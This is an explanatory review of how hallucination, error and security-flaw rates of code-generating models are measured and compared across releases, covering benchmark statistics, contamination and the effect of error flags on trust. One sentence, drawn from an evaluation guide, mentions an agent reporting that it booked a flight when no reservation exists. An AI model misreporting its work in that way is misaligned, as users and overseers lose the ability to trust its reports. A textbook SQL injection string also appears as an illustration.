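# Hallucination and error rates of code-generating models: how they are measured, how they have changed across releases, and what error flags do to users' trust

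## What counts as an error, a hallucination and calibrated trust

Code-generating models are large language models that write programs or parts of programs from a description in ordinary language or from the code around a gap. They learn from very large collections of source code and produce code one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The code often works. When it fails, it either relies on something that does not exist, such as an invented function, or uses real functions but does the task incorrectly. Since 2021, researchers have tried to measure how often each kind of failure happens, whether newer models do better, and whether automatic warnings help programmers tell good generated code from bad.

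Programmers use these models through three kinds of tool. A completion tool, such as the early GitHub Copilot, suggests the next line or lines in the editor as the programmer types. A chat assistant takes a request in words and returns code for the user to copy, usually with an explanation. An agent edits the files itself, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes an agent as a language model inside a harness, the program that controls the model's input, its tools and when it stops. Agents are now widely used. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions in which roughly 235,000 people used its agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026.

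The kind of tool affects what researchers can measure. They can check whether a single suggested line is right, or run the whole block of code from a chat answer against tests. An agent also leaves a long record of its work, which Anthropic's guide to evaluations separates from the outcome, the state of things when the agent stops. For example, an agent can report that it booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Agents can also remove some faults before anyone sees them. A call to a function that does not exist usually crashes the program the first time it runs, so the finished work contains only the invented calls that the agent did not remove.

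### Errors and hallucinations

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) classifies a fault as a code error if a perfect debugger could repair the code without replacing what it relies on. If the only repair is to replace what the code relies on, the fault is a code hallucination.

Their example of an error is a quicksort, a standard sorting method, with one boundary set wrongly. The method is real, and the fix is to change the boundary. One hallucination appeared in a Java program that MiniMax-M3, one of their 17 models, wrote to keep several servers in agreement. The program called `CompletableFuture.delayedRun`. `CompletableFuture` is a real part of Java's standard library, but it has no method called `delayedRun`, so someone has to replace the call. A false claim in a comment can also make a working program a hallucination, such as a comment saying that the program factors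 large numbers by a "Jordan-Perron breakthrough" method, which doesn't exist.

Any rule for separating errors from hallucinations will leave some borderline cases. Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, describe a program meant to find the point farthest from a reference point, which requires the length of each vector. The model used `np.abs`, a real function in the Python library NumPy that returns the absolute value of each component separately. Given (3, −4), it returns (3, 4), but the vector's length is 5. Zhuo and colleagues call this "intent misuse" and distinguish it from invented methods. Dasu and colleagues count such a case as an error if the function could meet the requirement on some reading, and as a hallucination if the model attributes to the function a behaviour it does not have. The same line of code could therefore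 change category because of the comment above it.

A bigger problem is that other researchers draw the line elsewhere. Zhuo and colleagues' own definition of hallucination includes methods and parameters that exist but that the task does not need. Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* describes two other schemes, one with a category for faulty logic and one that includes repetition and dead code (code that never has any effect). Dead code is an error by the test above, because a perfect debugger could delete it. A study that counts faulty logic as hallucination will report a higher hallucination rate from the same outputs than one that does not. Comparing two published rates is useful only after checking what each study counted.

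Hallucinations and other errors can both break a program, but it is useful to separate them, partly because different checks catch them. A compiler or a lookup in a package registry will expose most invented names without any knowledge of what the program is for, while finding an off-by-one mistake requires knowing what the right answer looks like. The causes probably differ as well. Joseph Spracklen, who studies invented package names, told Communications of the ACM that a model can produce the first half of a plausible name and then have to continue, even though there may be no continuation that leads to a real package. Michael Pradel, a software engineering researcher, also told the magazine that training rarely teaches models to say they do not know.

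Ordinary tests cannot separate hallucinations from other errors, since an invented function and a misplaced boundary both cause a test to fail. An error rate from a test suite therefore mixes the two unless someone sorts the failures. Dasu and colleagues built a fuller taxonomy on this distinction and avoided the problem by testing models with requests that nobody could satisfy.

### What the rate is a share of

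Suppose a researcher sends a model 100 requests. In 20 of its answers, the model declines or states that the request cannot be met, and these count as refusals. The other 80 answers name 160 packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that a programmer can install from a public registry. Eight of those packages, spread over six answers, do not exist. The hallucination rate can correctly be reported as 5% (8 of 160 package mentions), 6% (6 of 100 answers), or 7.5% (6 of the 80 answers that were not refusals).

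They also change in different ways when the model's behavior changes. In the second row below, the same model refuses three times as often, but the answers it does give are unchanged. In the third row, it names twice as many packages, and all the extra ones are real.

| Answers to 100 requests | Share of mentions | Share of all answers | Share of answers that were not refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
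| 20 refusals; 160 packages named, 8 invented, in 6 answers | 5% | 6% | 7.5% |
| 60 refusals; 80 packages named, 4 invented, in 3 answers | 5% | 3% | 7.5% |
| 20 refusals; 320 packages named, 8 invented, in 6 answers | 2.5% | 6% | 7.5% |

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports the first two of these rates, as the mention-level and the generation-level rate. Of the five models in the study, GPT-5.4-mini had the worst mention-level rate but the best generation-level rate, mainly because it refused nearly a third of the prompts. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts the share of prompts that led to at least one invented package, so its percentages should be compared with generation-level rates, not mention-level ones.

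The last column of the table never changes, but it is safe to use only if refusals fall at random. A model that refuses the requests on which it would have invented something will look better on the rest, and Churilov warns that the prompts GPT-5.4-mini answered may not be a random subset. No choice of denominator removes the effect of refusals, so a study should report the refusal rate next to whichever rate it chooses. Test suites score a refusal as a failure, so a more cautious model can lower its hallucination rate and its pass rate at the same time.

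### Sampling error

Even a well-defined rate is measured on a limited set of tasks, and a different set would have produced a different number. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical pool and estimates how far the score on the sample is likely to be from the score on the whole pool. For pass/fail tasks, the standard error of a pass rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of p.

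If a model passes 60% of 80 independent tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/80), or about 5.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly plus or minus 11 points, so the model's underlying pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 71%.

If the next release scores 65%, it passes four more of the 80 tasks. The standard error of a difference between two separate scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), here about 7.6 points, so the interval around the five-point gain runs from about −10 to +20. Miller advises comparing the two models task by task on the same tasks, because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and that shared difficulty cancels out. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the interval shrinks to about plus or minus 11 points, which still includes zero. The new release may well be better, but 80 tasks are too few to show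 it. By the same formulas, the interval around an observed five-point gain would only just exclude zero with about 360 tasks, or about 720 without the pairing.

That example assumes the tasks are independent. When tasks come in related groups, each one adds less information than an independent task would. Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error three times larger on one reading test with many questions per passage. Taking many coding tasks from a single project could cause the same problem.

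Chance also enters through the model. It picks each token partly at random, so it can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much this contributes. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, under two different prompts, with five runs of each. The variance of a score splits into two parts:

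Variance = (σ_b² + μ_w/R) / N

Here N is the number of problems and R the number of runs per problem. σ_b² measures how much the problems differ in difficulty for that model, and μ_w is the average variation between runs of the same problem. Adding problems shrinks both terms, but adding runs shrinks only the second. The second term was small because on about four problems in five a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%. Of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking, 12 were too close to separate. Zhou and colleagues ran most of the models at a low temperature, which makes the choice of token less random, so run-to-run variation would probably matter more at the temperatures common in other studies.

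Chance affects agents' results more, since one different step early on can change the rest of the attempt. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. The score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka made 52 identical runs of a single task for each of six pairings of agent and model. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. On *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of changing web applications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.001 apart, much less than the roughly 0.025 by which each varied from run to run.

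Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several runs per task, while Zhou and colleagues found that extra runs added little precision. Both can be right, depending on the question. If the question is which release does better on a particular benchmark, the tasks are fixed, so the only uncertainty is run-to-run variation, which more runs reduce. If the question is which release will do better on code nobody has tested yet, which is what most leaderboard readers want to know, the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty, and adding tasks helps more than repeating runs.

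### Comparing one release with the next

Confidence interval formulas account for random variation but not for changes in test conditions, which can move a score by more than the interval allows. A difference between two releases can be attributed to the models only if five things stay the same.

- The prompts. Both releases need the same requests in the same words.
- The settings, among them temperature, the limit on answer length and the amount of reasoning the model may do before it answers. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at minimal reasoning effort to save money, and counts this among the study's confounders.
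- The tools, including the harness and the machine. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking from a change of harness alone.
- The scoring. Churilov rescored the same stored answers with live registry checks and a rule that excused correct import statements, and every model's rate fell by about a fifth. Nothing about the models had changed.
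- The tier. Developers sell small, cheap models and large, expensive ones under the same family name. A comparison of last year's large model with this year's small one mixes progress with size.

People often forget that the machine running a benchmark can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Only the limits on computing resources varied, and scores differed by 6 points between the tightest and loosest setups. Anthropic suggests scepticism about any lead below 3 points until developers document and match their setups. Epoch AI also got different scores when it ran the same open models through different hosting providers, in some cases because a provider cut answers short.

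Prompts that stay fixed for years become public, and later models may have trained on them. This contamination makes newer releases look better than they are. Churilov reused prompts that had been public since January 2025 and notes that leakage could have lowered the measured rates. Fresh prompts avoid this problem, but their results can't be compared directly with older figures. The cleanest design is therefore to run both the old and new releases on fresh prompts, if the old one is still available.

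A standard harness isolates the model, but it has a drawback too, because users get the model inside the developer's own product, which may suit it much better. Epoch AI treats comparing models and finding out what the best available system can do as separate purposes. A study that changes the model and harness together can show whether the product improved, but not whether the model did.

### Calibrated trust

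However low a model's error rate, someone has to decide whether to keep each piece of code it writes. The terms for describing that decision are older than code generation. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviewed research on how people work with autopilots, factory controls and similar machinery. It defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from trust. An operator may trust a system, for example, but not have time to switch it on.

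Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and it can be too high or too low. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and put the benefits of automation at risk. For generated code, over-reliance means accepting wrong code, and under-reliance means rejecting correct code.

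Matching trust to reliability on average is not enough, though. If a tool's code is right 70% of the time and a programmer accepts a random 70% of its suggestions, overall trust matches overall reliability, but the programmer catches mistakes no better than chance. Trust also has to vary with the individual piece of code, because the same tool can produce a correct function and a wrong one within a minute. This is close to what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability.

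One measure of calibrated trust is the percentage of correct code a person accepts minus the percentage of wrong code they accept. Someone who accepts 70% of code at random scores 70 − 70 = 0. Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything also scores 0. Someone who accepts all the correct code and rejects all the wrong code scores 100.

The measure is most useful for judging an error flag, an automatic signal that a piece of code may be wrong. Suppose a programmer sees 70 correct and 30 wrong suggestions, and without a flag accepts 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones, a difference of 30 points. A flag that makes the programmer warier of everything might lower those rates to 70% and 40%. The programmer then accepts 12 wrong suggestions instead of 18, which looks like success in a study that counts only mistakes. But the programmer also rejects 14 more correct suggestions,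 and the difference is still 30 points, so the flag has reduced trust without calibrating it. A flag that changed the rates to 80% and 20% would raise the difference to 60 points.

The measure gives equal weight to rejecting a good line and accepting a security hole, though few employers would consider them equally bad. It is also subject to sampling error in both groups. With 70 correct and 30 wrong suggestions, and each decision treated as independent, the first difference of 30 points has an interval of about plus or minus 19 points. The measure can be calculated only if someone knows which code is wrong, which is easy to arrange in an experiment but hard in an office.

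Asking people how confident they are would be easier than counting what they accept and reject, but confidence seems a poor substitute. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts by researchers of a task they had done with an AI tool. Just over half described running the code to check it, about 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned a review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the checks they reported, but it was related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. The accounts are recollections and may leave out some checks. Still, a programmer can feel sure about code on very little evidence, which a count of acceptances and rejections would pick up but a questionnaire might miss.

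## 2021 to 2023: Error rates from test suites

Before 2021, researchers often scored generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. A common measure was BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts the short word sequences two texts share. But a correct program can share little text with the reference, and one wrong character can break a program that otherwise matches it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, the OpenAI model family behind the first GitHub Copilot, and tested BLEU on its output. On four randomly chosen problems, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped so much that a higher score did not reliably indicate a working program.

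HumanEval, the benchmark built to test Codex, scores programs by running them. Each of its 164 problems gives the name and inputs of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, such as adding up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. The model writes the function, which must pass all of the problem's tests, 7.7 on average. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, where more than ten repositories held solutions to problems from a single programming contest site.

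The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-J, an open model, solved about 11%, and GPT-3 solved none. On artificial tasks that chained simple text operations, each extra operation in the instructions cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of two to three.

A month later, Google researchers published a similar benchmark, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), which has 974 short Python tasks from crowdworkers, with three tests each. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) reported in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* that their largest model could solve 59.6% of the tasks, counting a task as solved if any of 80 attempts passed. Only about 15 to 17% of the individual attempts passed. Because the model had 80 attempts at each task, its score isn't directly comparable to Codex's, which was about half as high.

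### One attempt or many

This kind of score is usually called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If each attempt at a problem passes independently with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Since p is unknown, researchers generate n programs and count the number c that pass. Chen and colleagues showed that substituting c/n for p in the formula underestimates pass@k on average.

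Their own method counts groups. From n programs, there are C(n, k) ways to choose a group of k. A group contains no working program only if all its members come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) groups like that. The share of groups with at least one working program is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark score is the average of this estimate over all problems. The estimate is right on average because the programs in any group of k are independent attempts, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over many such groups doesn't change the expected value.

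Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and three pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, so pass@1 is 30%. For k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five programs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The shortcut would have given 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

A programmer who takes the first answer gets the pass@1 result, which here is an error rate of 70%. The 92% applies only to someone who gets five programs and can reliably tell which one works. Chen and colleagues compare this to having an oracle that knows the tests. With 100 attempts, a further-trained version of Codex wrote at least one passing program for 77.5% of the problems. When they picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability for each problem, 44.5% passed. An agent with good tests to run can get closer to the higher figure than someone reading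 a suggestion in an editor usually can.

A benchmark's average pass@1 isn't enough to calculate pass@5. A model that always solves three problems in ten and never solves the other seven scores 30% on both. The two figures also often come from different settings. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because a higher temperature produces more varied programs, which makes it more likely that at least one works.

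Most developers of code models report pass@1, as *PythonSaga* (2024) notes, but they generate very different numbers of programs per problem. The developers of StarCoder generated 200 for open models and 20 for models they reached through a paid service. Generating fewer programs makes the score less precise but doesn't bias it.

### Wrong programs that pass

A program can pass every test and still be wrong. One MBPP task is to write a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Every passing program from Google's best model removed all the occurrences, and the tests did not catch this because none of their strings contained the character more than twice. Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 tasks. The model solved 33 of them under the original tests but only 29 under the harder ones, so about 12% of the apparent successes were false.

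Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, did this on a much larger scale for HumanEval, with a tool called EvalPlus. It works in three steps:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing tests, then suggests about 30 difficult inputs for each problem.
2. A program makes small changes to those inputs, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it has about 1,000 more.
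3. The tool runs the model's program and the reference solution on every input, and the model's program fails if the outputs ever differ.

The researchers also wrote rules for 83 of the problems to screen out inputs the function was never meant to handle. The average number of tests per problem rose from fewer than 10 to 764.

Scores fell for almost all of the 26 models. GPT-4 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT from 73.2% to 63.4%. GPT-4's measured error rate therefore doubled, from 11.6% to 23.8%, and about one in seven of its programs that had counted as correct was wrong. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT moved ahead of it, but only by about two and six problems out of 164, too few to establish which models are better.

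The choice of tests seems to matter more than their number. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on a reduced set of about 16 tests per problem, chosen partly because they had caught other models' mistakes, which was close to its score on the full set. Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions. One was supposed to check dates but rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing bracket, an error that none of the original tests had caught.

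Benchmarks can also make models look worse than they are. Austin and colleagues edited 100 MBPP tasks to remove ambiguities and fix bad tests, and the share that their largest model could solve within 80 attempts rose from 63% to 79%. Flawed tasks had caused some of the earlier failures. Better tests of this kind still check only what a program returns, so they can miss security flaws.

### Scores up to 2026

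Most of the available HumanEval scores for later models come from developers or from websites that collect results, such as CodeSOTA and Wizwand's *Programming on HumanEval (test)*. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) covers the later Codex models. OpenAI's results appear in a copy on ecosyste.ms and in a summary called *OpenAI Simple Evals*.

| Model | Year | HumanEval, one attempt | Source |
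|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 2021 | 28.8% | Chen and colleagues |
| code-davinci-002 | 2022 | 47.0% | *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 67% | Wizwand |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 90.2% | CodeSOTA |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | 2024 | 93.7% | CodeSOTA |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 2025 | 97.6% | ecosyste.ms |
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | 2025 | 99.3% | *OpenAI Simple Evals* |

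The overall rise is far too large to be noise, but the individual steps are less certain. GPT-4 is listed here at 67%, while Liu and colleagues measured 88.4% on the original tests, probably because they used a different prompt or a later version of the model. Prompts have also changed. Codex continued the text of an unfinished function, whereas OpenAI's *simple evals*, the code behind the last two scores, favours plain instructions and lets the model reason before it answers.

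By 2025, the top models had little room left to improve on the benchmark. The top two scores in the table are about three problems apart, and the formula for comparing two separate scores gives an interval of roughly plus or minus 2.7 points around that gap, which is wider than the gap itself. CodeSOTA puts the best models of 2026 at about 99% and calls the benchmark effectively solved. In November 2026, LLM Reference recorded a score of 92.1% for Sarvam-30B, as reported by its developer, Sarvam. That score is higher than GPT-4o's in 2024.

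MBPP scores are nearly as high. A CodeSOTA ranking from 2026 lists o4-mini at 94.9%, o3-mini at 93.3%, Claude Opus 4 at 92% and GPT-4.1 at 90.9%. The benchmark has about 500 tasks, which is just enough to distinguish the first model from the fourth but too few to distinguish models ranked next to each other.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that seems achievable, and they give HumanEval as an example. Saturation can mean that models have mastered the task, and today's models can clearly write short, well-specified Python functions. But GPT-4's score fell considerably on improved tests, so a score of 99% on HumanEval's original tests doesn't mean that 99% of the programs are correct.

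*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that records of how models reached correct answers still help predict how models will do on harder tasks, though the predictions can fail when a new model works very differently from earlier ones.

### Contamination and dated problems

High scores may also reflect contamination, since HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021. Austin and colleagues checked their own training data and found that only 32 of the 974 MBPP tasks had more than half of their solution's lines in any one document. This suggests that contamination was limited for their model, which was trained before MBPP came out, but the result doesn't apply to models trained afterwards. Developers can filter out copies, but a reworded problem can get past the filter.

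*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and recorded when each one appeared. It tests each model only on problems published after the model's training data ends, or after the model's release if the developer hasn't given a training cutoff.

The dates also revealed a likely case of contamination. A DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters, released in autumn 2023, passed about 60% of the problems that the contest site LeetCode published in May 2023 and almost none of those from September. GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop, which suggests that the later problems weren't much harder. DeepSeek's scores also stayed fairly steady on problems from another site, AtCoder. The simplest explanation is that its training data included LeetCode problems.

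A model can also become too specialised in HumanEval's style without having seen the exact problems. A small DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on HumanEval with the EvalPlus tests but only 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Most of the open models with large gaps like this had additional training on instructions and examples. The base versions did about equally well on both benchmarks, so Jain and colleagues suspected that the additional training data was too narrow.

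Problems with known publication dates no longer test a model fairly once it has trained on them. A fair comparison of two releases must use problems published after both, which leaves fewer problems and a wider margin of error. Jain and colleagues had to drop 162 of their 511 problems to keep only those published after the DeepSeek release.

Fresh problems can also become too easy. Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the score gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error to get R, then computing exp(−R²). An index of 1 means no separation. On LiveCodeBench, the top five models were within 3.9 points of each other and the index was 0.77, which they class as high. However, they treat a benchmark of n tasks as if it had only √n, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating their results, so LiveCodeBench's 1,000 tasks count as about 32. With all 1,000, the standard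 error would be about 1.4 points instead of 7.6, and the first and fifth models would be clearly different. LiveCodeBench probably still separated the leading models better than that rating suggests.

### What a failed test leaves out

Chen and colleagues saw Codex use functions and variables that did not exist, but HumanEval's pass rates don't separate these failures from ordinary errors. Error messages can narrow down the cause. Among the failed programs from the largest model that Austin and colleagues tested, over 63% ran and returned a wrong answer, and the rest crashed or weren't valid Python. A call to an invented function would normally cause a crash, but so would an ordinary error such as division by zero. Running the code also can't expose false claims in comments, which Python ignores.

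In its edition updated to June 2026, *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 126 studies. The most commonly reported bugs affected what the code does and how stably it runs, and the studies attributed a substantial proportion of them to hallucination. Short Python exercises may not be the best way to find hallucinations, since most need only the language's basic features, so a model has little need for unfamiliar libraries.

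## 2021 to 2026: Security flaws in generated code

A program can handle every ordinary input correctly and still be open to attack. Suppose a website looks up a user with the database query `SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '...'` and pastes the visitor's input between the quotation marks. This works for "alice". But if a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes true for every row, and the site returns everybody's records. This attack is called SQL injection. The usual defence is a prepared statement, which sends the query and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database never treats the input as a command.

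Both versions would pass tests like HumanEval's unless the tests included the hostile input. The unsafe version is a code error rather than a hallucination, because every function it uses exists.

### GitHub Copilot in 2021

GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. Two months later, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) reported how often Copilot wrote insecure code. Each of its 89 scenarios was an unfinished program that Copilot could complete safely or unsafely. Most covered 18 of the 25 flaws on a yearly list of the most dangerous, published by MITRE, a US non-profit. Others varied the wording and surroundings of a single database task, or asked for chip designs in the language Verilog.

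The researchers requested up to 25 suggestions per scenario and dropped duplicates and code that wouldn't compile. They then checked each program for the one flaw its scenario was meant to provoke. Where possible they used CodeQL, a static scanner from GitHub, which reads code without running it and can, for example, trace whether text from a web request reaches a database query. They judged the rest by hand.

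| Scenarios | Number | Programs | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 common software flaws | 54 | 1,084 | 477 (44%) |
| Variations on one database task | 17 | 407 | 152 (37%) |
| Chip designs in Verilog | 18 | 198 | 56 (28%) |
| All | 89 | 1,689 | 685 (41%) |

The published overall figure is 40.73%, slightly higher than the 40.6% calculated from the three parts combined. Copilot's top suggestion, which a hurried user is most likely to accept, was vulnerable in 35 of the 89 scenarios. In the first group, half the C programs were vulnerable, compared with 38% of the Python programs.

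Some of the scoring rules made Copilot look safer. Pearce and colleagues counted only definite flaws and ignored any flaw other than the one they were looking for. If Copilot passed a query to a function that didn't exist, such as `construct_sql()`, they assumed the missing function was safe, so a hallucination could lower the measured flaw rate. They also didn't check whether the programs worked.

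However, the researchers chose the scenarios because a flaw was possible, so the 41% rate doesn't apply to all of Copilot's code. For example, a function that sorts a list has no query that an attacker could inject code into. The researchers also didn't give the tasks to human programmers, so the figure can't show whether Copilot was more likely to write insecure code than the people using it.

Variations on the database task suggest that Copilot copied safe or unsafe practices from the surrounding code. With the original prompt, 6 of 25 programs were vulnerable. When the researchers added a safe database function elsewhere in the file, none of 18 programs was vulnerable. When they added an unsafe one, 17 of 18 were. Asking for the code "in a secure manner" did not seem to help. It produced 10 vulnerable programs out of 25, and the difference from the original result could be due to chance.

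### Veracode's repeated test

One study of one product can't show whether later models improved. Veracode, which sells code scanners, has run the same kind of test on successive models since July 2025, when it published its first results in *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (Veracode, 2025).

Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) describes a test of 80 tasks. Each task is a single function with part of its body missing and a comment describing what belongs there, such as fetching a user's details from a database. The model can fill the gap safely or unsafely, and the prompt doesn't mention security. The tasks cover four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four flaws (SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection), with five tasks for each combination. Veracode runs its own static scanner on the completed function.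 The security pass rate is the share of tasks in which the scanner doesn't find the flaw.

Veracode deliberately leaves out the rest of the program because existing code could make the model's output more or less secure, as it did with Copilot. This makes the models easier to compare but takes away information that a programmer or an agent would normally have.

Veracode published later results in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) and an October announcement (2026).

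| Test round | Models | Average security pass rate | Best score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | More than 100 | 55% | Not given |
| October 2025 | 20 listed | 57% (calculated from the list) | GPT-5 Mini, 72% |
| Spring 2026 | Latest flagship models | About 55% | Not given |
| July 2026 | 11 new models | 56% | GPT-5.5, 68% |
| October 2026 | 18 | 62% | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, 73% |

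According to Veracode, the share of models' answers with valid syntax rose from about 50% in 2023 to more than 95% by spring 2026, while security barely changed.

Veracode suggests that the difference comes from the training data. Programmers rarely publish code that doesn't compile, but they publish a lot of insecure code, and nothing marks it as insecure. A model therefore learns to produce both secure and insecure code. This would also explain why Java has the lowest score, at 28.5% in July 2025, since much public Java code dates from before programmers widely recognised SQL injection. Pearce and colleagues had seen something similar in Copilot, which often protected passwords with MD5, a method that was once considered secure. The explanation is plausible, but Veracode hasn't tested it by training a model on different data.

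Veracode's test, like the Copilot one, used only tasks chosen because they offer a chance to make a particular mistake. It therefore can't show how much of all AI-generated code contains known vulnerabilities, though Veracode has also described the result as showing that nearly half does.

### Why some flaws are harder to avoid

The average combines two very different groups of results. The 2025 and spring figures below come from Veracode. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) lists the figures for July and October 2026.

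| Flaw | July 2025 | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 80% | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 14% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Average of the four | 48% | 49% | 49% | 50% |

To avoid SQL injection and weak cryptography, a model only has to choose the right function, because the same choice is safe in every case. A prepared statement works whether the value comes from a user or from the program itself, and a strong encryption method is secure whatever it encrypts.

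Cross-site scripting happens when a web page displays a visitor's text without neutralising it. If the text contains a script, the next visitor's browser will run it. The defence is to escape the text, for example by replacing `<` with `&lt;`. But escaping text that another function has already escaped makes the page show stray symbols, and escaping the site's own HTML breaks the page, so the programmer needs to know where the text came from and what has already been done to it.

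The danger of log injection also depends on whether the logged value came from a user, perhaps through several functions and a database. If a program writes usernames to its log, someone can register a name that contains a line break followed by a fake entry, such as a record of a successful login.

In Veracode's test, the model sees only one function and often can't tell whether a value needs cleaning. Veracode acknowledged this in its first report, which noted that models sometimes cleaned a value only because of its name, such as "username". A model could clean every value just in case, but the low scores suggest that most don't.

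The Copilot results show how much test design affects measured vulnerability rates. Of Copilot's programs, 12 of 63 were vulnerable in the cross-site scripting scenarios, compared with 33 of 57 for SQL injection. Veracode found the reverse pattern. In one of the scripting scenarios, the prompt showed that the username came from the web address. Pearce and colleagues also counted code as not vulnerable when it passed the username to a page template that might escape it. Neither set of results gives a general rate for cross-site scripting.

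In spring 2026, Veracode argued that current language models aren't built to follow data through a program, and that detecting these flaws therefore "remains beyond reach". Its test can't establish this because it doesn't give the models a larger program to follow data through.

The best scores also count against the claim. A model that passed all 40 SQL injection and cryptography tasks and failed the other 40 would score 50%. To reach 72%, as GPT-5 Mini did in October 2025, a model must also pass at least about 18 of the other 40, assuming that nearly all of its answers compiled. That pass rate is far above the average for those flaws. GPT-5 Mini may have cleaned more values only as a precaution, but it could write the safer code.

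The scanner may also contribute to the low scores. Veracode chose flaws that its scanner detects accurately, but it didn't review the results by hand, and the scanner ignores the order of statements and which branch a program follows. A scanner of this kind might flag a program that is safe because it rejects any username with a line break before logging it. An independent check of a few hundred answers would show how often this happens.

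### How much security improved in 2026

Veracode called the October 2026 average of 62% the first meaningful gain since the series began. It also said the new best score of 73% beat a "previous high of 68%". That was the best score in July 2026, but in November 2025 Veracode (2025) had called GPT-5 Mini's 72% the highest recorded to date. The record therefore rose by one point in a year, which is less than one task out of 80.

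The rise in the average is harder to interpret. Veracode described July's 56% as an average over more than 100 models and four rounds of testing, while Vonk found that October's 62% is the average of the 18 models on the new leaderboard. If both descriptions are right, October's figure covers only one round and isn't directly comparable to July's. July's leaderboard had 11 models, so even a comparison of the two latest rounds would involve different sets of models. Part of the rise could come from adding stronger models.

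Vonk also noticed that the published breakdowns don't average out to the headline 62%. The rates for the four flaws average 50.4%, and those for the four languages average 52.9%. If each flaw has the same number of tasks, the three-point rise in cross-site scripting adds less than one point to the overall average.

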